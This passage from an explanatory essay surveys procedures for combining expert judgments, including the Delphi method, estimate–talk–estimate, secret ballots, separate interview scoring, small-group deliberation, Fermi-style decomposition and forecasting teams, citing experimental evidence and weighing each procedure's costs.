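4. The organiser repeats this until the answers stop changing much, and then usually takes the median.

Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative expert to dominate, and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. In an early test, published by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their final ones from 167 to 360. The experts converged, but nobody has tested whether they were right.

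In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed later experiments that used questions with known answers. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of independent estimates in 12 of 16 studies and less accurate in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five of eight studies and worse in one. Many of these studies used students and simplified versions of the method, so the results may not apply to experts who exchange detailed reasons over several weeks.

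When experts see only one another's numerical estimates, the average improves only if the less accurate experts tend to revise theirs more, as they did in Becker and colleagues' decentralised networks. Sharing reasons as well lets an expert point out a fact that the others have overlooked, which can move the whole group's estimates in the right direction.

### Estimate, talk, estimate

A group that can meet may prefer *estimate–talk–estimate*. Members write down their own estimates, discuss the question, and then each write down a new estimate in private. The organiser averages the new estimates, so members can learn from the discussion without having to endorse a group figure they don't believe.

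In 1973 David Gustafson and colleagues compared four methods for judging probabilities. Groups that estimated, talked and estimated again were the most accurate, and groups that exchanged written estimates without talking were the least accurate. In 1981, however, Gregory Fischer found hardly any difference between such methods.

A larger comparison by Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong (2011) was also inconclusive. They gave 227 people ten factual questions whose answers were percentages, and ordinary meetings, estimate–talk–estimate and Delphi did not differ reliably in accuracy. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of people's first estimates, while estimate–talk–estimate groups did little better than that average. Nobody in this experiment held special information, so the groups had less to gain from talking than a committee of specialists would.

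None of this shows that either method is generally more accurate. Estimate–talk–estimate is quicker and lets people question one another, while Delphi better protects independence when members would hesitate to contradict someone in the room.

### Secret ballots

A secret ballot helps people who have kept their own opinion but are afraid to express it, but not people whom others have already persuaded. Urfalino and Costa, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, note that secrecy has to be compulsory to protect voters fully. If voters can choose to show their votes, anyone with power over a voter can demand to see that person's vote, and refusing will look suspicious.

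The FDA has never adopted secret ballots for its expert panels. It considers them generally inappropriate because each opinion "should be clearly understood and identified with that expert". Critics have often worried about the experts' ties to drug companies, and a secret vote would free an expert from pressure by a company that had paid her. But it would also protect an expert who wanted to do the company a favour. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham preferred open voting in general, because he thought public opinion holds voters to their duty, but he preferred secret voting where openness would leave voters exposed to pressure from particular interests.

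Open, simultaneous voting is a compromise. Members can't copy votes they haven't seen, and they still have to answer for their own. But a member who can guess how her colleagues will vote, and knows they will soon see her vote, may still go along with them to avoid trouble.

### Scoring candidates before conferring

Employers can apply the same idea to job interviews. Before the interviews, they agree on a few qualities the job requires and on what counts as a good answer. Each interviewer then independently scores the candidate on every quality, and they compare scores only after everyone has finished. If two scores differ widely, they discuss what each interviewer noticed.

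Suppose two interviewers' scores are each typically off by 10 points, with unrelated errors. The average of their scores is then typically off by 7.1 points. If the second interviewer hears the first one's score and moves halfway towards it before writing down her own, the average is typically off by 7.9 points. The average is only slightly less accurate, but the two scores differ by half as much, so the employer will be more confident in it.

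In 1995 James Conway and colleagues combined studies of how closely interviewers' ratings agree. The average correlation was 0.77 when interviewers had sat in the same interview and 0.53 when they had interviewed the candidate separately. Part of this gap is harmless, because people who hear the same answers should give more similar ratings. But a candidate who has one bad hour will also mislead everyone in the room, even if each interviewer scores independently. Separate interviews will correct that, but they take more of everybody's time.

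Greater agreement between interviewers doesn't seem to mean better hiring. In 1994 Michael McDaniel and colleagues found that panel interviews predicted job performance no better than interviews by one person. Their data could not show whether separate scoring would have changed this, and few studies have tested separate scoring directly in real hiring. The case for it rests mostly on the arithmetic and on conformity experiments in other settings.

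### Many small discussions

Most of these procedures limit what people learn from one another before they answer. But discussion can also correct an error that everyone shares, which averaging independent estimates cannot do.

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested this at a public event in Buenos Aires and published the results in 2018. They asked a crowd of 5,180 people questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individuals' initial answers.

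Twenty people talking in small groups can outperform thousands of individuals if the thousands share a bias. Suppose individual guesses are too low by 30 on average, and discussion reduces this bias to 10. The average of a few groups will then be closer to the truth than the average of thousands of individuals, even though it contains more random error. Because the groups don't talk to each other, a mistake in one cannot spread to the rest.

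Because the experiment in Buenos Aires left no record of what people said, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated it in chatrooms with 125 groups of four. The groups' agreed answers were again more accurate than the averages of their members' first answers, with errors about 40% smaller, so something in the discussions had helped beyond combining numbers.

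### Breaking an estimate into parts

Some of the chatroom groups compared their first guesses and settled on a number in between. Others worked out a new answer from things they knew better. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, they might suppose that it is about as tall as a building with 100 floors, each 3.5 metres high. That gives 350 metres, which is within 30 metres of the truth. The researchers call this *collective Fermi estimation*, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for such rough calculations.

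Groups that relied more on this method had smaller errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.20). In a second study, the researchers told 30 groups to break the problem into parts and another 30 to share and combine their first estimates. The groups that broke the problem into parts were more accurate by about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.04). Stafford points out in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* that 30 groups per condition is not many. The effect size and p value also suggest that the researchers counted every answer as a separate observation, although answers from the same group are probably related. If so, the evidence is weaker than the p value implies.

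In a third study, 80 people used the method in groups and 80 used it alone. Both improved, but those in groups improved more. Someone working alone may not notice that a building with 100 floors is a bad comparison, but in a group of four, any member might notice.

Breaking a problem into parts helps only if people know the parts much better than the whole. If people estimate a building's height by multiplying the number of floors by the height of each, and both guesses are typically off by 20% with unrelated errors, the result is typically off by about 28%. That is an improvement for people whose direct guesses are off by half, but not for an architect whose direct guess would be off by 10%. And if many groups learn the same way of dividing a problem, a mistake in that method will affect them all.

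### When talking makes a vote worse

Votes can respond to discussion differently from estimates. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, had 250 students in groups of five judge whether political and factual statements were true. Some groups voted without any contact, and others could first chat online for up to three minutes. Burdea and Woon sorted the statements by how many people had judged them correctly beforehand:

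| Statements | Individual votes correct, no chat | Individual votes correct, chat | Majorities correct, no chat | Majorities correct, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |

Chatting made individual votes more accurate at every level of difficulty, but it made majorities less accurate on easy statements because members who had talked mostly voted alike. By Condorcet's arithmetic, five independent voters who are each right 77% of the time produce a correct majority 92% of the time, exactly as the groups without chat did. Voters who chatted were each right 81% of the time. If they had still been independent, their majorities would have been right 95% of the time, but they were right only 83% of the time, hardly better than a single voter.

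On hard statements, most people were wrong at first, so independent voting reduced accuracy. Chatting helped partly because someone with the right answer could convince the others before the majority outvoted her.

Groups should therefore discuss a question when most members are likely to be wrong about it, and vote without discussion when most are likely to be right. But they often can't tell which case they are in, because a statement that misleads most people probably feels easy to them. As a precaution, members can vote privately before and after the discussion. If the majority answer changes, they can check which new fact or argument changed it, and look again if they find none.

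### Forecasting teams

The Good Judgment Project provides evidence about discussions that last for months. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events in a tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues randomly assigned some to work alone and others to online teams. Team members shared information and criticised one another's reasoning, but each still made their own forecast.

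Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that in the first year, teams were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone. The project had advised the teams on how to question one another and warned them about groupthink, so this is evidence for well-prepared discussion rather than meetings in general. Unlike most committees, the forecasters also learned how events turned out and received scores.

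The researchers then put the most accurate 2% into elite teams, which did better still. This is weaker evidence that teamwork helps, because these people were unusually able and keen, and they knew the project had selected them for their accuracy.

Sharing information also changes how to combine forecasts. If ten people each give an event a 70% chance based on separate evidence, their combined evidence justifies a forecast above 70%. The project therefore often moved its average forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. Tetlock and Gardner say this helped much less with the elite teams, whose members had already pooled what they knew. If ten members all say 70% after a thorough discussion, their combined evidence may justify only 70%.

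### What the procedures cost

The next table matches each procedure to the failure it addresses and lists what it doesn't prevent.

| Procedure | Failure it addresses | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Private estimates before discussion | The first speaker shapes everyone's answer | Errors from a shared source |
| Voting at once | Later voters copy earlier ones | Pressure during the discussion |
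| Delphi method | Senior or talkative members dominate | A bias that all the experts share |
| Estimate–talk–estimate | People endorse a consensus they don't believe | A confident member persuading others of a mistake |
| Secret ballot | People vote to please others | Opinions that have already changed |
| Separate interview scores | One interviewer's impression sways the rest | Interviewers who all prefer people like themselves |
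| Several small discussion groups | A mistake spreads through the whole crowd | A mistake that every group makes |
| Breaking an estimate into parts | People share a poor first guess | A mistake in the method itself |

Most of these procedures take time. In the chatroom experiments, four people spent five minutes discussing each question, which adds up to 20 minutes of working time per question. An organiser could have collected about 32 individual answers in that time, at the speed people answered when they first worked alone. Discussion is worth the extra time when people share a bias, but collecting more answers is better when their errors are mostly unrelated. A Delphi study can take weeks, which is too long in an emergency.

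Keeping people apart can also deprive them of useful explanations. When FDA panels voted in turn, a member who raised an overlooked risk while explaining her vote could change the votes after hers. Now members explain their votes only after everyone has voted, so they need to raise everything that matters in the discussion beforehand. A chair could help by asking each member before the vote whether anything is missing.

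Secrecy also lets people cast careless or self-interested votes without having to answer for them. In 1993, members of the committee that sets American interest rates learned that the public would eventually be able to read transcripts of their meetings. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) compared what members said before and after. Less experienced members seemed to prepare more thoroughly afterwards, but also to conform more. By the researchers' measure of influence, the benefit was larger than the harm. The study concerns published discussions, not secret votes, but it suggests that people may do better work when they know others will judge it.

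Open votes also inform those who receive the advice. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that officials valued the votes because they make the panels' deliberations clearer. In July 2026 a panel voted 8–6, with one abstention, in favour of letting pharmacies prepare two peptides, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. A recommendation without the vote count would have hidden how divided the experts were.

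A quick decision is sometimes worth more than an accurate one. Suppose a firm is choosing between two suppliers, and the better one is worth £5,000 more. A careful procedure raises the chance of choosing it from 60% to 90%, which is worth £1,500 on average. If each week of delay costs £2,000, the firm should not spend an extra week on the choice.

In other decisions, people need to do the same thing, whatever it is. If five departments that share files each choose the best software independently, they may end up with programs that can't open one another's documents. Averaging their choices doesn't help, because there is usually no sensible compromise between two programs. The departments would do better to let one of them choose and have the others use the same program.
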